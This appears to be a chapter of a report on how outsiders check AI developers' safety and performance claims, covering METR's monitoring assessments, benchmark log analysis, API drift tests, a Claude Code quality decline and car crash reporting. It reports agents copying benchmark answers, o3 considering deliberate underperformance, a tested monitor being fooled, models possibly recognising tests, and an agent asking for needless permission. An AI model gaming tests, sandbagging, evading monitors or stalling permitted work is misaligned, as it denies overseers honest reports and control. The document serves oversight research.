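Realistic synthetic attacks are also hard to make. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Monitors are models too, so one that recognises a transcript as a test might flag attacks there that it would miss in ordinary traffic, which would make the published detection rate too high.

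### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside check on internal monitoring so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose.

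METR assessed whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. This is only partly reassuring, because a company has to notice something, for example through offline monitoring, before it investigates.

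METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR was more optimistic about monitoring agents by reading their reasoning. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a model planning something difficult would probably have to write its plan where a monitor could read it. METR based this view on the models' architecture, tests of how they performed without written reasoning, and experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

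The word "intentionally" matters because Anthropic's August post discloses that a fraction of its training runs had trained on the model's reasoning by accident. The company tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, after METR's assessment period had ended, Anthropic decided to freeze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly because of this discovery. The discovery suggests that a company's statement about its intentions is weaker evidence than a check of its training records, though it doesn't refute METR's conclusion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than reading its actions alone, but might prove fragile.

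METR tested monitoring directly at one company, Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent three weeks with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled some of the monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses. According to METR, the monitors did not read the researcher's own notes, as they might read a model's reasoning, and would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had. METR therefore expects that current models would find it very hard to do the same. As METR noted in March, the exercise covered only a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. For the other three companies, METR's account of monitoring depends much more on what the companies told it.

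METR had more independence than in its earlier work with developers. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they saw a draft a week before publication. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens. But the developers made and held all the internal records, and they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, and that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

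Any company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its information. The public report would not have mentioned a company that left this way, so readers cannot tell whether any companies besides the four named ones started the pilot.

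## Checking published results against agent logs and outside tests

METR could read the four companies' internal records only because the companies let it. Outsiders need less cooperation to check claims about a model already on sale. They can run a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) themselves and read the agents' logs, or send the model the same prompts repeatedly to test whether its behaviour has changed. In both cases they make and hold the records themselves, but those records cover only their own use of the model.

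### Logs behind benchmark scores

A benchmark score usually shows only how many tasks an agent passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that scores alone can't support three conclusions people draw from them: that the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, that this ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy. They read hundreds of agent logs from well-known benchmarks, grouped the problems they found, and compared them with evaluation reports from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and others.

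Benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Some web-browsing agents found a benchmark's answers on a public site and copied them. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, agents looked up later versions of the code in the project's history. Setup and scoring errors made other scores too low. Researchers at Transluce improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing software packages, and a scoring bug in one of METR's benchmarks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

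The second conclusion fails when a solution passes the test but nobody would want to use it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the share of agents' fixes that software maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference fixes, so METR accounted for their strictness by measuring both figures against the results for those fixes.

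On safety, Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its score was the same as if it had never considered doing badly.

Their main example is the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow a written policy. They used evaluations of 13 models, scored by pass^5, the estimated share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly five times out of five. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two language models the transcripts, the policy and the official answers, asked them whether the agent had deserved to pass, and checked each task by hand.

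They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine the official answer contradicted the policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in the other eight the database or the grading was wrong. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

If the first figure is an average over all 50 tasks, the agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues removed. The score doubled partly because removing any 25 tasks that agents nearly always failed would roughly double it, even if those tasks were merely hard. The result therefore depends on whether the removed tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 20 of the 25, which is decent evidence that most of them are. The team also flagged four tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound.

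The logs also revealed differences in behavior that an airline would have missed by comparing agents' scores alone. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Developers rarely publish the logs behind the scores they announce. Kirgis and colleagues want them to release these logs routinely, with restricted access where trade secrets or privacy require it. Without the logs, outsiders can still rerun the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 56.7, where Anthropic reported 53.4, and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 51.4, where Anthropic reported 51.6. These results are close, but even a larger gap would not have shown that Anthropic's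 figures were wrong, because the software around a model also affects its score. In the same tests, OpenAI's models did between 4% and 25% better with OpenAI's own coding software than with a plain command line.

### Checking an automated reader against people

Few researchers can read thousands of transcripts, so most use a language model to search them. Dubois and colleagues recommend seven steps: define the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs in a database, read some of them, narrow the question, build an automated reader (which they call a scanner), check it against human labels, and use the results.

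In their cybersecurity example, the keyword search had missed some of the agents' refusals. They replaced it with a language model that read each whole transcript and chose one of four labels:

- no refusal;
- partial refusal, where the agent objected but then made real progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoided the task without saying so;
- critical refusal, where it kept refusing and never tried.

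They recommend that a scanner explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Some of their early scanners tried to continue the agent's task instead of grading it.

To check the scanner, researchers select transcripts from every category, including ones in which it found nothing, since those are the only place to look for events it missed. People then label the transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but a question of judgment needs several people because they will often disagree. Researchers can summarise the comparison with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the detection rate):

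F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 400 samples, Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred, and 99.0% accuracy across the four labels. These scores are high, but a researcher on the project supplied the human labels. After reviewing the results, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. A scanner adjusted to fit one set of labels may do worse on new transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues advise using a separate set for the final check where possible.

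Automated readers did much less well on τ-Bench, where they had to judge whether a task was fair. This table compares three other reviews with the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

Anyone who had relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. The comparison may overstate how well the two models did, because Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after the models had produced a first list. The human labels are also disputable, since the two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

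### Testing which model a provider serves

A developer's published results describe the model as it was during testing. Customers usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers, and they can't see what is running. To save money or add features, a provider might compress the model, retrain it slightly or add a hidden watermark to its text. To detect such changes, an outsider has to compare two collections of answers with a statistical method called a two-sample test. Comparing two single answers isn't enough, because even an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

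Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version for language models. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which the two texts match. This count is the pair's similarity.
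3. The tester calculates the distance between the collections: average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them. If both come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
4. The tester shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one.
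5. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, the tester concludes that the models differ.

The limit is the test's false-alarm rate, so at 5%, about one in 20 comparisons between identical models will show a difference. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference, and it depends on the size of the change and the number of answers. With a 5% limit and 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking. Power was much lower for the mildest compression. The test almost always detected the substitution of an unrelated model, but it detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

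In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from Meta's originals, including all of Perplexity's. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, the researchers would expect fewer than one false alarm. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1.

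A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse, since distance from the original was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on coding tasks. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says nobody shared the work with the providers before publication.

Gao and colleagues could obtain a trusted copy because Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can compare the answers from those companies' APIs only with earlier answers from the same APIs. That comparison can show that a model has changed since March, but not that the March model was the one described in the system card.

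### Cheaper tests that can run every hour

Testing hundreds of endpoints every hour soon becomes expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using the log probability (the logarithm of the probability) that some APIs return with each token. They send the letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log probabilities at two times. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

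The cheaper test was also more sensitive. On a set of mostly small changes that Chauvin and colleagues created, it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the older test. They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers. The method can't identify what changed, and new hardware can look much like a new model. It also requires the provider to return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

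Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by looking for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. When only two tokens are in contention, the chance of the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose that d is 0.01 and a small change to the model turns it into −0.01. At a temperature of 1, P falls from 50.2% to 49.8%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it falls from 73% to 27%, and a few dozen requests would usually be enough to reveal the change.

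To find such prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs that Chauvin and colleagues tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only the model's text output. They tried it on 131 endpoints at 34 providers.

These methods look for drift, meaning changes to a service that keeps the same model name. Deliberate substitution is harder to catch. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that Cai and colleagues found tests that use only a model's outputs unreliable against subtle substitutions. A cheating provider could probably recognise an hourly request containing only the letter "x" and send it to the unaltered model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues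 that, according to *Referential Security*, resists such evasion. It ranks one answer per prompt from the API against about 100 from a trusted copy, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models either.

### Public trackers and their false alarms

A tester who repeats a test every day also repeats the chance of a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the expected number in a year with no real change is

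365 × 0.05 ≈ 18

The chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 79%. If the tester announced a change only after alarms on two consecutive days, the expected number of false alarms would fall to about one a year, assuming results on different days were independent. This rule would also lower the test's power, because a test that catches a given change 77% of the time would catch it on both of two particular days only about 60% of the time.

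Public trackers of coding agents have this problem. MarginLab runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, every day on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes its statement that it has no affiliation with the developers of leading models. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the pass rate has to move before the tracker treats a change as statistically significant. If the tracker uses the usual 5% limit, we can estimate its chance of detecting a real drop of four percentage points:

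| Period | Tasks | Change needed, in points | Chance of detecting a 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 | 9% |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 | 37% |
| Month | 1,400 | 2.3 | 93% |

A drop of this size is realistic. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed out that MarginLab's tracker showed a significant fall of about 4% over the previous month. The daily figure is almost useless for detecting such a change, because 9% is barely above the 5% that the tracker would flag by chance. The monthly figure is much better, but by then users may have put up with the problem for weeks.

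Another public tracker plots daily results for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, the tracker's maker, Brown, draws a 90% confidence interval around each day's result. Even if an agent never changed, we would expect its true pass rate to fall outside that day's interval on nine or ten of the 95 days.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

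In spring 2026, users' logs pointed to a decline in Claude Code three weeks before Anthropic explained it. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip company AMD, posted her analysis on GitHub on 2 April. It covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. Claw Times, citing The Register, gives two of her measurements. The number of times an automatic check caught the agent stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission rose from zero before 8 March to an average of ten a day through the end of the month. The average number of times the agent read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to two.

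Anthropic published its post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April. It attributed the complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | In effect | Timing relative to Laurenzo's post |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Began four days before her measurements worsened |
| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Began a week before the post |
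| Instruction to write more briefly | 16 to 20 April | Began two weeks after the post |

The two accounts partly agree. Artificial Intelligence Pulse's *Claude Code’s Performance Degrades Significantly for Complex Engineering Tasks Following February Updates* (2026) says that the GitHub report linked the decline to a reduction in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic then hid from users. Anthropic's first cause, lower effort, supports part of this explanation because lower effort means less reasoning. But Anthropic doesn't count hiding the reasoning as a cause. If the reasoning is hidden, a user's log can't show whether the model reasoned less or only displayed less.

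The dates don't fully match either. Laurenzo blamed updates in February, and TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* also dates her complaint to around that month, but all the causes Anthropic gave began in March or April. The post-mortem may have left out an earlier problem, or her team may have dated the decline too early. Her logs came from one company's work and had no comparison group, although she described that work as very consistent. The logs are good evidence that something changed in early March, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

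Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. Some staff were using a different version of Claude Code from customers, and two unrelated changes hid the reasoning bug during the investigation. Anthropic says that users' feedback and the reproducible examples they posted allowed it to find and fix the problems. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, agreed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints had reflected real problems and wrote that the models themselves were not the cause. He relied on Anthropic's account of the causes.

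The tests described earlier would probably have missed at least two of the three changes. Anthropic says that the API was unaffected, so a test that queried the model directly should have found nothing. The reasoning bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which happens when a user goes to lunch but probably not during an automated benchmark. The instruction to write briefly lasted four days and lowered the score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3%. If it lowered MarginLab's pass rate by three points, the tracker would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the drop with 200 tasks. The instruction was also introduced on the same day as Claude Opus 4.7, and because the tracker always uses the newest model, its results would have mixed the two effects.

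### Internal use, private conversations and rare events

Outside testers can query only what a company sells. The internal models in OpenAI's July 2026 post had no public endpoint, and neither did the agent whose sub-agent deleted running jobs at Anthropic. An outsider could verify every published benchmark score for a company's products without learning how the company's own staff use AI.

Testers also can't see what a model writes to other customers. A provider might use a cheaper version at busy times or for certain kinds of request, and a tester who sends simple prompts at quiet times would never encounter it. Faults can also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A tester with typical traffic would have hit the fault in at most about one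 in six requests, and the normal answers to the rest would have made it harder to detect.

Rare events are even harder to detect. A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day completes 18,250 in a year. If agents took a reportable action in 20 sessions out of a million, as in the earlier example, the tracker would have about a 31% chance of encountering at least one that year. The real chance is probably lower, because benchmark tasks seldom give an agent access to other people's machines, money or private files. Even if such an action occurred, the pass rate would not show it, and the tester would find it only by reading the transcript.

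## Automated vehicles: crash data beside manufacturers' reports

Cars are one of the few uses of AI in which outsiders can compare recorded data with reports that companies must file by law. A car stores data about the impact when it crashes, and in the United States the manufacturer must tell the government about many crashes that involve automation. A crash also leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police report, so it is harder to miss than an AI agent's misbehavior inside a company, which outsiders may never hear about.

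Many new cars have partial automation, which engineers call Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, and regulators call it an automated driving system.

### What a car stores and what it sends

A car's event data recorder saves a short stretch of data around a crash, much like the triggered recorders for AI agents. When the car's motion changes more sharply than a set limit, it keeps measurements such as speed, braking and steering from the preceding seconds. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, describes the US rules for these recorders.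 Cars are not required to have one, but the government estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models do. Any recorder that is installed must save certain data. A 2024 amendment lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20, but manufacturers still don't have to save whether an automated system was steering.

A recorder can also miss a crash. After a 2024 collision in Philadelphia, police found that the recorder in a Toyota Prius held data on three events, none of them related to the crash. The recorder worked only with the ignition on, and the car was probably off when the other vehicle hit it.

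Telematics is data that a car sends to its manufacturer over a mobile or Wi-Fi network, and the manufacturer chooses what the car sends and when. Police can download an event data recorder, and the manufacturer can receive telematics, without the other knowing. Telematics can also be missing for some cars if drivers are able to refuse it. Ford asks drivers to consent to data sharing before they first use BlueCruise, but owners can later withdraw consent and keep using the system.

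### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021. The current rules, in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to named companies that make vehicles or automation equipment, including software, or that operate vehicles with automated driving systems. The order does not require private drivers to report.

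A company must report a crash on a public road within five calendar days of learning about it if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and at least one of these things happened:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles;
- any of the vehicles needed towing, but only if the company's own vehicle had an automated driving system.

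Companies must also file monthly reports on some less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage.

Without the 30-second rule, a crash would go unreported if the driver grabbed the wheel, or the system switched itself off, just before impact. The rule also covers failed attempts to switch the system on. A report therefore doesn't show that automation caused the crash, or even that it was on at the moment of impact.

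The duty to report begins when a company has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines as information from any source, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But the order doesn't require companies to look for crashes, so they don't have to report those they never hear about.

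NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to continue the reporting for three more years, explains why the 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users. The one-day deadline kept companies' staff on call at weekends, while NHTSA's own follow-up often took several days to begin.

The amendment also removed two useful cross-checks. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, so a lack of reports could now mean that a company's reporting had failed. If a carmaker and a software developer both know of a crash, only one has to report it, unless the other has materially different information. Duplicate reports had shown that both companies' reporting was working, though NHTSA found, perhaps rightly, that they had little value for its investigations and sometimes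 caused confusion.

### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. On 3 March in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and two people died. Both Ford drivers were using BlueCruise hands-free, and neither they nor their cars braked or steered away. The NTSB concluded that both drivers were distracted and relied too heavily on the automation, and that alcohol also impaired the Philadelphia driver.

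Each Ford had several ways of recording what happened:

| Record | What Ford set it to save | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and steering for 5 seconds before impact | Saved | Saved |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of the driver's gaze for 5 seconds before impact, and one photograph | Saved | Saved |
| BlueCruise module | What the camera and radar detected in the last 2 seconds, and six images of the road | Nothing | Saved |
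| Telematic One | Speed, location and BlueCruise status every second on approved roads | Ended 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from that trip |
| Telematic Two | Changes in the driver's attention and any alerts, from a random sample of cars | Last entry 6 seconds before | Last entry 23 seconds before |

Ford suggested that the BlueCruise module in San Antonio had lost electrical power before it could save its data. But police photographs and body-camera video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power. The NTSB could not establish why the module failed.

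Neither telematics programme sent direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, because Ford had designed them to evaluate BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when its staff read a post by the driver on an online forum. It obtained the police report and notified NHTSA the next day, so it apparently met the one-day deadline then in force, even though the regulator heard about a death two weeks after the crash. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. A state police officer had asked the NTSB whether it had experience with BlueCruise.

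Ford may have had enough data to identify the Philadelphia crash much sooner. Its records show that the car automatically began a call to the emergency services about two seconds after the crash, although the NTSB could not confirm that Philadelphia's emergency services received it. The call data didn't show whether BlueCruise was on, but Telematic Two had recorded BlueCruise in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the crash, within the 30-second window. If both sets of data reached Ford promptly, matching them would have revealed a crash that it probably had to report. Ford had not set up either programme for this purpose. It also normally removes identifying details from telematics data, although it can link the data to a particular car for an investigation.

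The investigation relied on Ford to read the data. The NTSB took the modules out of the cars, but Ford had to decrypt the data, using a special tool from a supplier for the driver-monitoring module. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's data had some outside support, since one driver told police that BlueCruise was on and the other said her car was in "auto drive" mode.

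Both drivers' accounts differed from the recorded data. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road" and did not recall any alerts. The car had alerted him twice in the last 29 seconds before the crash, and he had looked at the road for about one of the last five seconds. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, but the recorded speed was 72 mph.

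The driver-monitoring data were also misleading. In San Antonio, the system classified the driver as attentive because even a 0.2-second glance at the road reset its timer. In Philadelphia, it recorded that the driver was looking at the windshield, while its photograph showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position and told him to look at a phone, and the system recorded "Front Windshield" each time. Anyone who had only the gaze data would have concluded that the Philadelphia driver was watching the road.

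### How manufacturers learn about crashes

Ford filed 35 reports on Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16, and the source of 11 is unknown. Ford listed telematics as the source of only two. One of these involved a test of a system still in development, and Ford wrote in its description of the other that the driver reported the crash.

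Ford also has to sort through many irrelevant notices. At least 92% of the incidents it screens come from its insurance-services company, and only about 8% to 14% of all incidents need further investigation. Most of the others are irrelevant because BlueCruise was not in use. These notices resemble a recorder's false triggers, but they come from ordinary insurance work.

The NTSB compared the number of Level 2 incidents that each manufacturer had reported over the same period:

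| Manufacturers | Incidents reported |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| One other manufacturer | 99 |
| One other manufacturer | 60 |
| Eight manufacturers | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine manufacturers | Fewer than 10 each |

Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports. Telematics was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports but, by our calculation from the NTSB's percentages, only about a quarter of other companies' reports. Without the reports that came from telematics, Tesla's share falls to about 56%. This is still not a fair comparison of safety, because the companies have different numbers of cars on the road and their drivers may use automation more or less often. Tesla might also have heard about some of the omitted crashes from customers if it had no telematics.

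Other automakers also sell many cars with similar features. In a study of manufacturers that account for 80% of US passenger vehicles, excluding Tesla, 54% of 2023 models had lane centring and 68% had adaptive cruise control. Together, these two functions make a Level 2 system. The NTSB concluded that companies were probably underreporting crashes and that the government's database did not show the full extent of the crashes.

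The counts can also mislead readers because they include only reported crashes. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* covered NHTSA's first release of the data, which listed 273 incidents for Tesla and 90 for Honda from July 2021 to May 2022. Its headline treats these as all the crashes. By the end of 2025, no manufacturer except Tesla had more than 99 reported incidents, so Honda's total had risen by at most nine in over three years. NHTSA may have removed some of Honda's early reports. If not, a change in which crashes Honda heard about or reported seems a likelier explanation than such a sudden improvement in safety.

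### What Tesla's telematics missed

Tesla's telematics also miss crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which accompanied the closing of an Autopilot investigation, Tesla largely received crash data only when an explosive safety device fired, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the hood mechanism that protects pedestrians. The car also needed a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the telematics had not reported to Tesla.

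To show how much this trigger could miss, NHTSA noted that only 18% of police-reported crashes nationally in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. The share of crashes Tesla detected may differ from 18%, because that figure covers all kinds of cars, and crashes with Autopilot on may be more or less severe than average. Tesla's trigger also includes tensioners and the hood, which would increase the number of crashes it detected, while lost connections would reduce it.

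The detection rate also depends on which crashes we count. Suppose 1,000 police-reported crashes involve one company's automated cars, and airbags deploy in 180. The company receives data on 90% of these, or 162. Suppose another 120 crashes are reportable because someone went to hospital or a car hit a pedestrian. Telematics would then detect 16% of the police-reported crashes but 54% of the 300 reportable ones. The 180 is based on NHTSA's percentage, and the other figures are invented. Nobody can calculate Tesla's real detection rate without an independent count of crashes in which Autopilot was on.

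The same trigger affects Tesla's published safety figures, which it typically expresses as miles driven per deployment of these devices. Comparing those figures with miles per police-reported crash for other cars would mean comparing mostly severe crashes with crashes of every kind, which could make Tesla's cars look several times safer than they are.

NHTSA also had to work out which reported crashes were relevant. According to its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and found that 467 fitted the patterns they were investigating. Of the rest, the other vehicle was at fault in 165, there was too little information to judge 131, and 81 were unrelated to the investigation or happened without Autopilot fully on. Whether these count as false triggers depends on what the reports are used for. A crash that another driver caused may still be reportable, but it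 provides little evidence about whether Autopilot is defective.

Investigators analyzed 446 of the crashes in detail, using video, event data recorders and other logs. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. NHTSA says the two analyses led to similar conclusions, but frontal collisions with something in the car's path made up 32% of the crashes in the detailed analysis and 13% in the other. The detailed analysis covered earlier years and included the collisions with emergency vehicles that had prompted the investigation, so it may have contained more frontal crashes from the start. The difference therefore doesn't show that Tesla's accounts were inaccurate.

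NHTSA also received reports of the 467 relevant crashes from several sources, including owners, Tesla directly, the Standing General Order and the media, and many crashes came from more than one of them. The two-record formula for estimating missing events would be unreliable here because both the direct reports and the reports under the order came from Tesla.

### Why better telematics can look like worse driving

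Here is an invented comparison of two companies whose cars drive the same distance with automation on:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with automation on | 100 million | 100 million |
| Reportable crashes | 200 | 300 |
| Share the company learns about | 80% | 10% |
| Crashes reported | 160 | 30 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 3 |

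Company B's cars crash 50% more often than Company A's, but its reported crash rate is less than a fifth as high. This could happen even if both companies report every crash they know about. Dividing by miles driven doesn't correct the comparison, because the crashes Company B never heard about are still missing from its count.

The notice rule can make this worse. A company that adds crash alerts to its telematics will have to file more reports and may get worse press coverage, while a competitor that does nothing stays within the rules. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, proposes that any company technically able to receive data from its vehicles be required to identify and report crashes. An AI developer would have the same incentive not to look for incidents under a law that required it to report only those it happened to discover.

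In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended to NHTSA that new cars with Level 2 systems automatically notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also recommended that these cars' event data recorders save whether the automation was available and on, any failed attempt to switch it on, alerts to the driver, and system faults. Automatic notification would reduce the differences between manufacturers, but the notice would still go to the company first, not the regulator. The recorder change would do more for independence, because police already download data from these recorders and could learn about the automation without relying on the manufacturer's account.

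The NTSB has asked for data like these since 2017. According to the NTSB, NHTSA listed a possible rule among its plans in 2024 but dropped it in 2025. The European Union has required all new passenger cars since July 2024 to have recorders that save the status of safety systems such as automatic braking and lane steering.

### Comparing company reports with police records

Police reports are a possible second record, but they cover different crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) described a forthcoming study of Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without a human ready to take over. The study excluded 25% of the unique company reports because the incident was not a crash, was not on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. Of the remaining crashes, 78% were judged less severe than those that human drivers typically report to police. That left about 16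 or 17 of every 100 reports for a comparison with human drivers.

Unlike Ford, the companies behind these vehicles reported so many minor scrapes that a simple count would have made the vehicles look worse than human drivers. The 2025 amendment excluded some of these incidents, but the IIHS doubts that the remaining reports match what people tell the police. It wants NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures, keep one main record for each crash, and state which level of automation was on immediately before impact.

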